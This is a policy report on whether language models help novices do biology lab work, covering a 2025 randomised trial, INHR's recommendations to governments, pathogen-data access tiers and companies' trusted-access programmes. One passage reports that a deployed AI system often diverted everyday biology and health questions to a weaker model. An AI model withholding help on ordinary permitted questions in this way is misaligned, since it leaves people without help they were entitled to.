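Measurements of this kind are expensive. The non-profit Active Site ran a trial to find out whether beginners could use AI models to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. One of the trial's senior authors explains in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, that this was unclear in early 2025, although the best models were already outscoring virologists on written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

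Researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do, not how well their safeguards worked.

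From late June to late August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included things they didn't need. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no teaching in biology. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

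The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Measure | With language models | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
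| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, from a statistical model | Not measured directly | Not measured directly | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

A ratio above 1 favours the group with language models. The researchers produced the last row after they had seen how few people finished. Their statistical model combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in individual skill, then estimated the effect on a typical task of this kind. The result was about 1.4 times the success rate, with an 86% probability that language models helped at all. (It is a coincidence that two of the intervals end at 2.62.)

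There were other signs of modest help. People with language models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely repeat one another.

### What so few successes can show

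Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead, so the order of the two groups means almost nothing. The interval for the effect is wide enough to include language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed with the internet and 40% with language models, far more than did. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that gap. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%. It had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

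The trial can't show that language models made no difference, but it is evidence against a very large effect in the conditions tested. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence" on that point. It is now hard to maintain that the chatbots of mid-2025 would make beginners five or ten times as successful at lab work, which someone could reasonably have believed before the trial.

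Forecasters had also expected a bigger difference. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with language models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double, which suggests they think a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause one. Their risk forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results, but they also saw one another's forecasts, so the results may not fully explain the change.

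The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and connect the steps. But an attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks, practise with the models at home and ask friends for help, none of which the trial allowed.

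### What the transcripts add

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) disputes many people's conclusion that the trial proved hands-on skill is the real barrier. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, checked the participants' conversations with the language models against the laboratory notebooks.

They concentrated on the DNA task because part of it needs no manual skill. Before starting at the bench, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, which a language model ought to be good at. Sixty people in the language-model group requested materials, and in the original analysis the researchers recorded 56 of them as having asked for the correct ones. This suggested that those 56 had planned the task correctly. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the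 bench.

The notebooks, however, showed that many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four chose an unsuitable method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original figures.

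The 41% is probably too optimistic for the group as a whole. People who planned the work correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who planned it incorrectly might have failed at the bench anyway. Their recount also covers only the group with language models, so by itself it cannot show how much better or worse that group did than it would have with the internet. But the central point seems right and agrees with what Hong and colleagues had noticed themselves. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

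This matters for policy because wrong advice from a model protects only temporarily. The next model may correct bad instructions, but it may not help much if beginners fail because their hands are clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and that mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much less well. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but it relies on better answers on a screen, the same kind of evidence that led forecasters to expect too much from the first trial.

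The age of the models limits the trial. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and the results came out in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. The participant in Washington had complained about the same kind of delay, though a longer one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do, or of what might happen once people connect language models to specialised biological software and automated equipment.

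### How near is the danger?

The trial somewhat strengthened the sceptics' case, which was already good. Sara Hooker and co-authors, some of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, reviewed the research on chatbots and biological models. They found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and either used weak methods or didn't report them openly enough. On the available evidence, they saw no immediate risk from current models of either kind. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in that conclusion, but participants in the Washington roundtable, which was partly funded by an organisation very worried about AI, criticised the evidence in much the same way.

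Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, objects on practical grounds. He told Hindustan Times that getting genetic material into cells doesn't reliably produce a virus, and that moving from theory to practice is part of the difficulty. A scientist has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change. Past attempts also support the sceptics. According to one of the FAS background papers, most attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups failed because it is hard to obtain, grow and spread a pathogen.

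Test scores seem to answer Imperiale only partly. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting. Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent language models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who used language models scored 28%, higher than the experts but about half what the models scored alone, presumably because the novices didn't know what to ask or which answer to believe. In the trial, too, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

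The most direct reply to the sceptics is *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which objects that they treat tacit knowledge as one large barrier and instead divides it by how long each skill takes to learn. It estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a procedure in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has described before takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and thousands of school and university students enter a genetic engineering competition each year, so the basic skills are not rare.

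Most of those students had teachers and proper laboratories. The trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results support Jia and colleagues on the simpler skills. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about one participant in 17 completed all three core tasks, which suggests that a series of fairly ordinary steps can still be too hard for most beginners to complete in eight weeks.

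The argument therefore depends on which skills a serious attack needs. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, inexperience offers little protection and even modest help from a chatbot could matter. If an attack needs expert judgement, most novices will fail with or without AI, and the main concern is people who already have some training. The trial excluded such people, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from language models because they can recognise a bad answer. The question is hard to settle in public because convincing proof that an easy route exists would also be a guide to it.

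*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk. A trial of how often beginners complete a task can't measure how many people want to cause a pandemic, how long they would persist or whether somebody would stop them.

AI companies had to decide on precautions before any of this was resolved. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, strengthened theirs in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could seriously help novices. That standard is much lower than showing that models do give such help, and a null result based on nine successes would not have been enough to reverse the decision.

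## December 2025: the INHR recommendations to governments

In December 2025, INHR published twenty recommendations to governments. A group that included Americans, Chinese, Indians and Russians had spent the year working on them, while specialists disagreed about how near the danger was. The list contains no new evidence about uplift, but it is a useful example of how such texts are produced, because INHR states where the drafters met, who paid and which organisations agreed.

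### INHR and its dialogue

INHR is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva with a parent organisation in the United States. Its founding president, Eric Richardson, worked for the US State Department as a diplomat and lawyer until 2018. He now mediates between governments and "hard-to-reach actors", according to NCNK's *Eric Richardson*, a profile from the National Committee on North Korea. ICAS's *Eric Richardson*, a profile from the Institute for China-America Studies, adds that he headed the US team at the UN Human Rights Council from 2013 to 2016 and leads INHR's mediation work on AI. His background may explain why the recommendations open like a UN resolution, a format familiar to diplomats in Geneva, with paragraphs that begin "Recognizing", "Acknowledging" and "Appreciating".

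The recommendations grew out of a dialogue, mainly about the safety of military AI, that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The hosts call it trilateral because it has an American, a Chinese and an international side. Its members come from thirteen countries and include retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and people from companies. In Track II talks like these, participants don't speak for their governments, and the talks can continue even when official relations are bad.

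The same dialogue appears to have produced a similar text a year earlier. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a list of 22 practices for testing military AI, which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of discussion. Some of the same ideas appear in the biology list, such as testing whole systems as well as their parts, and paying special attention to "high consequence" events. But the military experts also wanted states to follow the precautionary principle, which means treating a new technology with caution while its effects are unknown or disputed. The biology list has no equivalent and includes several warnings against holding back innovation. One likely reason is that AI in biology has far more peaceful uses than AI in weapons.

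In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AIxBio, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025 the group consulted specialists at the AI4Good Summit and the BWC in Geneva, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and online. About nineteen months passed between the first meeting and publication. Members took part as individuals. INHR doesn't name them or describe their disagreements, so outsiders can't tell which proposals the group dropped or softened.

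The money came from Founders Pledge, a non-profit that helps entrepreneurs give to charity. Its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists a $200,000 grant to INHR for dialogues between the United States, China and other countries on AI and biosecurity and on advanced AI. The grant covered more than this one document. Founders Pledge considers the dialogues among the most cost-effective ways to influence international discussion of extreme AIxBio risks, but it gives no measure of their effect, and the report is partly an appeal for donations. The grant came from a fund for global catastrophic risks, and the recommendations deal only with catastrophic harms. Founders Pledge may have chosen INHR because it already shared the fund's concerns, so this overlap doesn't show that the funder influenced the text.

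CNAS received $250,000 from the same fund in 2025 for a separate dialogue with experts from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It has a policy against institutional endorsements, which let its experts help draft the INHR text without committing colleagues who may disagree. Its absence from the list is therefore not evidence that its experts disliked the result.

### The launch and the endorsers

INHR launched the recommendations on 12 December 2025 at an event alongside the BWC meeting at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. The event flyer, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025), schedules 45 minutes for it. The speakers were Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and R. S. Panwar, a lieutenant general at the United Services Institution of India. Richardson moderated. Cicero had co-written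 the 2024 *Science* article that called for compulsory evaluations of the most advanced biological models, and the new list is more cautious about such evaluations. The UN disarmament office hosts the recommendations on its meetings website, but they are not a UN document.

All three speakers came from organisations that had endorsed the text. Of the fourteen endorsers, four are wholly or partly Chinese. One of these is a plant-science laboratory within the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its endorsement is not the academy's. The other endorsers include a trade and development centre with a base in Guinea, a Russian university and IBBIS, the biosecurity organisation that NTI helped establish. No leading AI developer endorsed the list, although many of the recommendations would affect those companies most.

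### Only the worst harms

INHR limits the recommendations to highly capable models, both general-purpose and biological, and to "particularly high-consequence" outcomes that could have a global impact. These would include a pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen but not a laboratory accident that infects two workers. The preamble also mentions widespread harm to plants and animals, so a crop disease that ruined harvests on several continents would presumably count.

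Recommendation 5 gives the reason for the restriction. Identifying and reducing every kind of AIxBio risk is difficult, so governments should start with tests for the abilities that could lead to the gravest harm. The restriction probably also made agreement easier, since every government has reason to fear a pandemic, whatever it thinks about regulating ordinary biotechnology. It should also spare most researchers extra paperwork.

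INHR does not define "high-consequence", "highly capable" or "capabilities of concern", the three expressions that determine what the recommendations apply to. Its glossary covers only biosafety, biosecurity and the two kinds of model. Officials could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a toxin attack that killed thousands of people in one city but spread no further would be in scope. The scope is also hard to apply in practice because INHR defines it by outcomes, but a government has to decide what to do about a model before any outcome has occurred, and a model that could help someone cause a pandemic could probably help with something smaller too.

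### Training: recommendations 1 to 3

The first recommendation is to invest in education so that governments, companies and universities have people who can assess the misuse of advanced AI. The second is for governments to work with AI developers and specialists in biosafety and biosecurity on better ways to build and test models. Few people would object to either, and they address a real shortage of people who understand both virology and machine learning, but neither specifies how many people to train or in what subjects.

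The third recommendation, which is more original, is that governments should encourage investors and companies to provide AI startups with training in biosecurity, red-teaming and guardrails as a condition of funding, and should offer incentives for this where appropriate. New companies usually need investors' money long before regulators notice them, so the training could reach them early. It would not reach university groups that rely on research grants and release their models for free, and such groups make many of the biological models.

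### Evaluation and industry practice: recommendations 4 to 11

The second group is the largest and contains most of the changes that would affect AI developers. Recommendation 4 is that governments involve AI and biotechnology companies when planning codes of conduct or regulations. The codes or regulations should include standards for testing models before release, along with capability thresholds like those in the companies' own policies. A footnote cites the Tianjin guidelines for scientists as a precedent. Governments could also have developers of biological models assess the risks before building a model. This makes sense because these developers have few ways to prevent misuse later.

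Companies know their models best, so leaving them out would produce bad rules. But they also have an interest in weak rules, and the only protection against undue influence in INHR's recommendations is bringing other experts into the discussion.

Under Recommendation 5, governments should develop standards for testing the most dangerous abilities. Under Recommendation 6, they should then require these evaluations to be "regularized". The standards have to come first because developers can't comply with a requirement to run tests that don't exist yet. Recommendation 6 doesn't specify who would run the tests, or whether "regularized" means frequent, uniform or both.

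Under recommendation 7, governments should be able to carry out or oversee red-teaming themselves, as well as blue-teaming, which means fixing the weaknesses that red-teamers find. The testers should come from several sectors and may use AI to check their own work. Making an AI-designed organism is the surest way to find out whether it is dangerous, but it could also create the threat that the test was meant to prevent. INHR therefore wants testers to use safe substitute experiments where confirming a risk in the laboratory could produce something dangerous.

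Recommendation 8 is to test AI models, robots and other tools in combination. This is one of the better ideas on the list, because tests of single models would miss what an agent could do with several tools together. It is also hard to carry out, since different organisations usually own the components and INHR doesn't suggest which of them should be responsible for testing the combination.

Recommendation 9 is to offer financial or other incentives for developing safety measures, especially in academic laboratories. This partly makes up for the gap in recommendation 3.

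In recommendation 10, INHR says governments should analyse the benefits and dangers of different ways to release a model, including full open release, and consider when it might be appropriate to regulate open models with worrying capabilities. Limits could cover source code, training data, weights and documentation. For example, INHR suggests that governments might limit open access to the weights of a biological model trained on large amounts of sensitive data. A limit this narrow would leave nearly all open science unaffected, but someone would have to decide which data are sensitive, and INHR offers no list or method for that.

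Under Recommendation 11, governments should consider mandates and incentives where competition prevents good practice from spreading voluntarily, while weighing public safety against the risk of suppressing useful innovation. A company that spends three months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them, so even companies that want to be careful can end up neglecting safety.

### National governance: recommendations 12 to 16

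The third group begins with a national policy framework that would guide regulators, developers and scientists, and could help intelligence and counterterrorism agencies. Recommendation 13 adds an official body to connect the agencies responsible for national security, disease control and AI security. In many countries these agencies rarely work together, so a health ministry might never hear about a troubling model evaluation, and an AI institute might not know whom to contact about a suspicious outbreak.

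Recommendation 14 is that governments should assess the level of risk and design their policies with advice from developers, biosecurity experts, intelligence agencies and health officials. It overlaps a good deal with recommendations 4 and 12. Recommendation 15 is that they should treat different risks differently, for instance by separating accidents from misuse and general-purpose models from biological ones. This is sound advice, but the other recommendations mostly treat the two kinds of model alike, except for the early risk assessments in recommendation 4 and the example about weights in recommendation 10.

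Recommendation 16, the last in this group, is for synthesis screening policies that cover the makers and users of synthetic DNA and RNA as well as manufacturers of benchtop machines. It is the only one of the twenty recommendations that deals directly with turning a digital design into physical material. None of the twenty deals with outbreak detection, vaccines or treatments, so the list is almost entirely about prevention, unlike the Helena and NTI lists.

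### International cooperation: recommendations 17 to 20

Recommendation 17 asks states to reaffirm the norm against biological weapons and to consider a process that would give BWC members scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. The advice would help countries with few AI experts of their own, but it would not give the treaty a way to verify compliance.

Recommendation 18 supports talks about possible international agreements or institutions, without proposing one. Recommendation 19 repeats recommendation 13 almost word for word, except that the official body would deal with other governments. One office could presumably do both jobs. Finally, INHR recommends that governments set up lasting arrangements for sharing information about AIxBio threats, but it doesn't discuss what rival states would be willing to share. The heading of this group of recommendations refers to "chem-bio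 threats", but none of them mentions chemical weapons.

### How firm the wording is

The verbs vary a lot, and INHR reserves the firmest ones for measures that would cost developers the least freedom.

| Recommendation | Measure | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Regular evaluations for the most dangerous abilities | Require them |
| 6 | Consequences when an evaluation finds such an ability | "Actively consider" them |
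| 10 | Limits on open models | Consider when they might be appropriate |
| 11 | Mandates where competition defeats voluntary practice | Consider their usefulness |
| 16 | Screening of DNA orders | Establish policies, which "could include" legal requirements |
| 17 | Scientific advice for BWC members | Consider creating a process |
| 18 | International agreements or institutions | Investigate them through dialogue |

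The main weakness, shown in the two rows for recommendation 6, is that a government would make developers test their models but would only have to think about what happens if a model fails. INHR mentions "necessary remedial actions" but doesn't commit governments to any. The earlier proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues went further by allowing restrictions on release.

The sentence that introduces the list qualifies the word "require". It recommends that governments "consider the following measures", so strictly speaking INHR asks them to consider requiring evaluations. Another sentence, just before the first recommendation, is stronger and calls on governments to "explore and undertake actions". The text supports either a mild or a fairly demanding interpretation, and the endorsers may not all have had the same one in mind.

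### What a government could do at once

A government could carry out some of this within weeks. It could name one existing agency as the domestic and international contact point, which would fulfil recommendations 13 and 19, and invite developers and biosecurity specialists to a first meeting. Training courses and red-teaming would need a budget, but a country that already has an AI security institute could start them there. A government could also start on DNA screening by adapting rules or guidance from elsewhere.

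Before taking the more consequential measures, each government would have to make decisions that INHR leaves open. INHR calls for capability thresholds in Recommendation 4 but doesn't set any or specify who should. Without official thresholds, a government might end up adopting the ones companies wrote for themselves. None of the twenty recommendations has a deadline, and INHR doesn't rank them, apart from advising that the gravest risks be addressed first. INHR also doesn't estimate costs. Investors might pay for some of the training and governments for some of the incentives, but INHR doesn't settle who would pay for evaluations. A large AI company can afford them much more easily than four academics who release a free model.

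Leaving thresholds and deadlines open is defensible. INHR wrote for governments as different as those of China, India, Guinea and the United States, and a threshold or deadline that suited one might be useless to another. Precise technical thresholds also go out of date quickly. If the group had insisted on them, it might have lost several endorsers or never finished.

This flexibility makes it hard to check whether a government has followed the advice. A government could claim to have done everything on the list without restricting a single model. The recommendations are probably most useful to countries that have no AIxBio policy and want a checklist of subjects to cover. They are less useful to the European Union, which already has binding rules on evaluation.

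### Two versions

INHR expected the endorsers to change, and the back page of the December version directs readers to INHR's website for an up-to-date list. A second, undated copy from INHR, which was online by the end of May 2026, lists fifteen endorsers instead of fourteen. Thirteen endorsers appear in both versions. Only the undated copy lists Pour Demain, from Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, from Hong Kong, and only the December version lists St Petersburg State University.

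The twenty recommendations are also the same, except that the December version has a stray comma in recommendation 12 ("guide, regulators") that the undated copy doesn't. Both contain the misprint "manufactures" for "manufacturers" in recommendation 16.

The undated copy is probably the later one, because an editor is more likely to remove a stray comma than to add one, and a list of endorsers usually grows after a launch. AI Safety Asia also seems to have been working with INHR by early 2026. *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia* (2026), by AISA (apparently AI Safety Asia), is a registration form for a closed panel in New Delhi on 18 February, part of the official programme of the India AI Impact Summit. INHR and the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, were the hosts. The speakers were to include Richardson, Panwar, an adviser from Johns Hopkins and AISA's biosecurity director. The form doesn't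 mention the recommendations, so it is only weak evidence that the undated copy came later. Neither copy settles the question, and no third version has surfaced.

If the undated copy is later, two new organisations endorsed essentially the same text as the first fourteen, and the list lost its only Russian endorser, a university, although Russian experts had taken part in the dialogue. INHR gives no reason for the changes, and the university's absence is not evidence that it, let alone Russia, had turned against the recommendations. Revising the recommendations would be harder than changing the list of endorsers, because INHR would presumably have to ask every endorser to agree again.

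## 2026: limits on biological data and models

The most disputed recommendations concern who may have access to sensitive biological data and the most capable biological models. Biologists customarily share both freely, and most journals and many funders expect them to. Early in 2026, two groups published detailed plans for exceptions to this practice, one for models and the other for data. During the year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also began giving selected biologists access to systems withheld from most other people.

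### The proposal in *Science*

In February 2026 the law professor Doni Bloomfield, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu and others published *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* in *Science*. Bloomfield and Pannu had called for compulsory evaluations of biological models in the same journal in 2024. The 2026 paper concentrates on the data used to train the models. Computing power and code are widely available, but data on what makes a virus spread are expensive to produce and require expert laboratories. A government can protect such data before publication but can't retrieve them once they are online.

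The paper bases its method on privacy law. "Scientists broadly accept data-access limitations to protect privacy," according to a passage quoted by Newsmax. Researchers who want individual patients' genetic data often have to apply for it and accept conditions on its use. The paper proposes similar rules for what it calls a "narrow band" of new pathogen data.

Privacy rules are a mixed precedent for limits on biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed companion paper by some of the same authors, reports that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to consider a request for human genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. The comparison is also limited because removing names often makes patient data safe enough to share more widely, whereas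 in data on how a virus spreads, the part that could help an attacker is usually the part a vaccine researcher needs.

More than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues give a narrower account, in which the researchers supported data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and Bloomfield's team then devised tiers to help design such controls. The endorsements are therefore good evidence of support for data controls in principle, but not for each tier.

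### Five levels of data

The companion paper sorts data into levels by what an AI model could learn from them. The levels' names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | Kind of data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
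| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity and hardware security keys |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use, and work in a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance, and closer supervision in a secure environment |

In a secure environment of this kind, researchers run their code where the data is held and take away only results that have been checked. They could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers in England already study patient records in a similar way through OpenSAFELY. OpenSAFELY isn't used to train large AI models, which would need much more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories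 could use.

The vast majority of biological data would fall under Level 0 and stay open, and the rules would apply only to new data. Governments would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly is especially valuable then.

The proposal leaves existing data alone, which makes it easier to accept but weaker, because anyone can still train a model on the viral sequences that are already public. Level 1 is also broader than "narrow band" suggests, although its controls are fairly light. It would include new sequences from viruses that infect crops, livestock and people, and many ordinary laboratories produce such sequences.

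The levels are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more useful for building a dangerous model than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models can generally do this, level 1 is too low for some of the data in it, and the authors would have to revise the scheme.

New diseases are another difficulty. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher considers how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. The exemption would have helped once officials recognised the outbreak as significant. But in the first days they would have had to judge this with very little information, and a slow decision could have delayed work on tests and vaccines.

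### Who would decide, and when they would reconsider

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules specific enough for scientists to apply without guesswork, for example by listing virus families and quantities of data. The head of a laboratory would classify a project before collecting data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. The Board, or part of it, would directly review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

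The paper recommends against having the NIH run this permanently, because the agency would be supervising scientists whom it also funds. The paper's proposed rules would also cover companies, unlike many US research rules, which apply only to government grantees. If Congress is slow, however, the NIH or similar agencies could write the first version. Other countries would need similar rules, since a dataset posted openly in one country is available in all of them.

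The Board would revisit the details regularly. Experiments that train a model with and without a type of data, then compare the results, would provide useful evidence. A type of data that added little could then move to a lower level. The proposal sets no interval for these reviews and doesn't specify how large an effect would justify a change. Pannu told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do. She meant this as a reason to take precautions early, but it is an equally good reason to check later whether those precautions were right.

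Some developers leave data on human viruses out of training. This makes biological models noticeably worse at tasks involving those viruses, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that further training on such data can restore some of the ability. Pannu said these developers are making their best guess about which data matter, because no expert-backed guidance exists.

### Managed access, step by step

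Limits on new data don't help with a capable model that already exists. In 2024, Carter and colleagues called for a written framework for managing access to biodesign tools, and in January 2026 NTI published one, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It draws on six case studies, 15 further interviews and an online workshop, but Carter and Butchello alone are responsible for the text.

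A developer first assigns the tool one of four risk levels. A tool belongs at a higher level if it was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help with the assessment, but many developers have no access to them, so Carter and Butchello provide a list of possible misuses to consider. Developers therefore rate their own tools, and a developer who wants many users has a reason to choose a low level.

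The developer then decides whether users may download the whole model or only use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Checks for API access can be less strict because the host can see what users do and cut them off.

| Risk level | Example | Access through an API | Access to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
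| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not yet tested in the laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus commonly used to deliver gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool |
| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it |

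An institutional email address and a plausible affiliation may be enough for the lightest check. Where users also need a reason, the developer might ask for government identification or hold a video call, and look for publications or other links to science. The strictest check also covers project plans, for instance through a grant document. Carter and Butchello borrowed these steps from DNA companies, which check high-risk orders even more thoroughly.

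*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that keyword filters and output screening are fundamentally unsuitable for biological tools, because it is hard to predict what a sequence will do from the sequence itself. It proposes vetting people instead, with three tiers of customer checks inspired by rules against money laundering.

Once users have access, the host logs their activity and looks for anything unusual, such as a sudden increase in requests. If it finds something, it might question the user or refuse a request. A few of the people Carter and Butchello consulted suggested involving the police where warranted. Methods for monitoring biological tools are still underdeveloped, and a poor method would waste a lot of time on harmless work.

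NTI's framework has no appeal procedure. This omission matters because the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello do want transparent criteria that hosts apply consistently, and one interviewee wanted a person, not just software, to judge applications. Vetting can also put off legitimate users. Another interviewee said some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear they could lose funding over their research interests.

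### The companies' programmes

OpenAI has published the most about how its vetting works. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research, for approved organisations in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organisations worldwide could apply from September. To qualify, they must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring, while Research is for frontier work and includes a newer model.

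A separate programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

Anthropic offers the same model under two names, with different levels of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is only for people in its trusted-access programmes, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. For now, most biologists can't use either for professional work. Anthropic limits these biologists to its Opus-class models while it works with the US government on a life sciences programme, which has enrolled its first participants.

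Blocking by subject can also affect harmless questions. When people asked Claude Fable 5 about biology, the system often switched to a less capable model, even for everyday health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic evidently now considers most of the earlier switches unnecessary.

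Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) announced that trusted researchers would get the company's latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures, but it didn't explain how a researcher becomes trusted. Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge whether the selection is fair or how well it would keep out an impostor.

### An ordinary request

Suppose a vaccine group at an American university wants to use a model that predicts whether new variants of a respiratory virus will escape existing immunity. The model was trained on new laboratory data on a high-risk virus, so its developer puts it at NTI's level 4.

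The head of the group applies from her university address. The developer confirms her identity on a video call, finds her publications and reads a short explanation of why the group needs the model. These checks are enough for API access. To download the model, she would also have to document the project and agree not to share it. The group only needs predictions, so she chooses the API.

A research group might send a hosted biological model a few dozen requests a week about one virus for several months. If its account then sent thousands in one night about a different virus, the host could call the group to ask why. The most likely explanation would be a new student with a large project, but it could also be a stolen password. If the group had downloaded the model instead of using it through the host, nobody would have noticed the change.

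If she wanted GPT-Rosalind instead and her university had an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, she would request access through an administrator or the account team. Without one, she could apply under an academic plan for laboratories at US universities. Approval for her laboratory would not cover the whole university. If OpenAI refused, she could follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact support, but OpenAI mentions no independent body that could overrule it.

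A similar group in Nairobi might pass NTI's checks just as easily if the reviewer was willing to look up an unfamiliar institution. But it couldn't use OpenAI's academic plan and would need an eligible institution with a business or enterprise agreement.

### The dispute over open release

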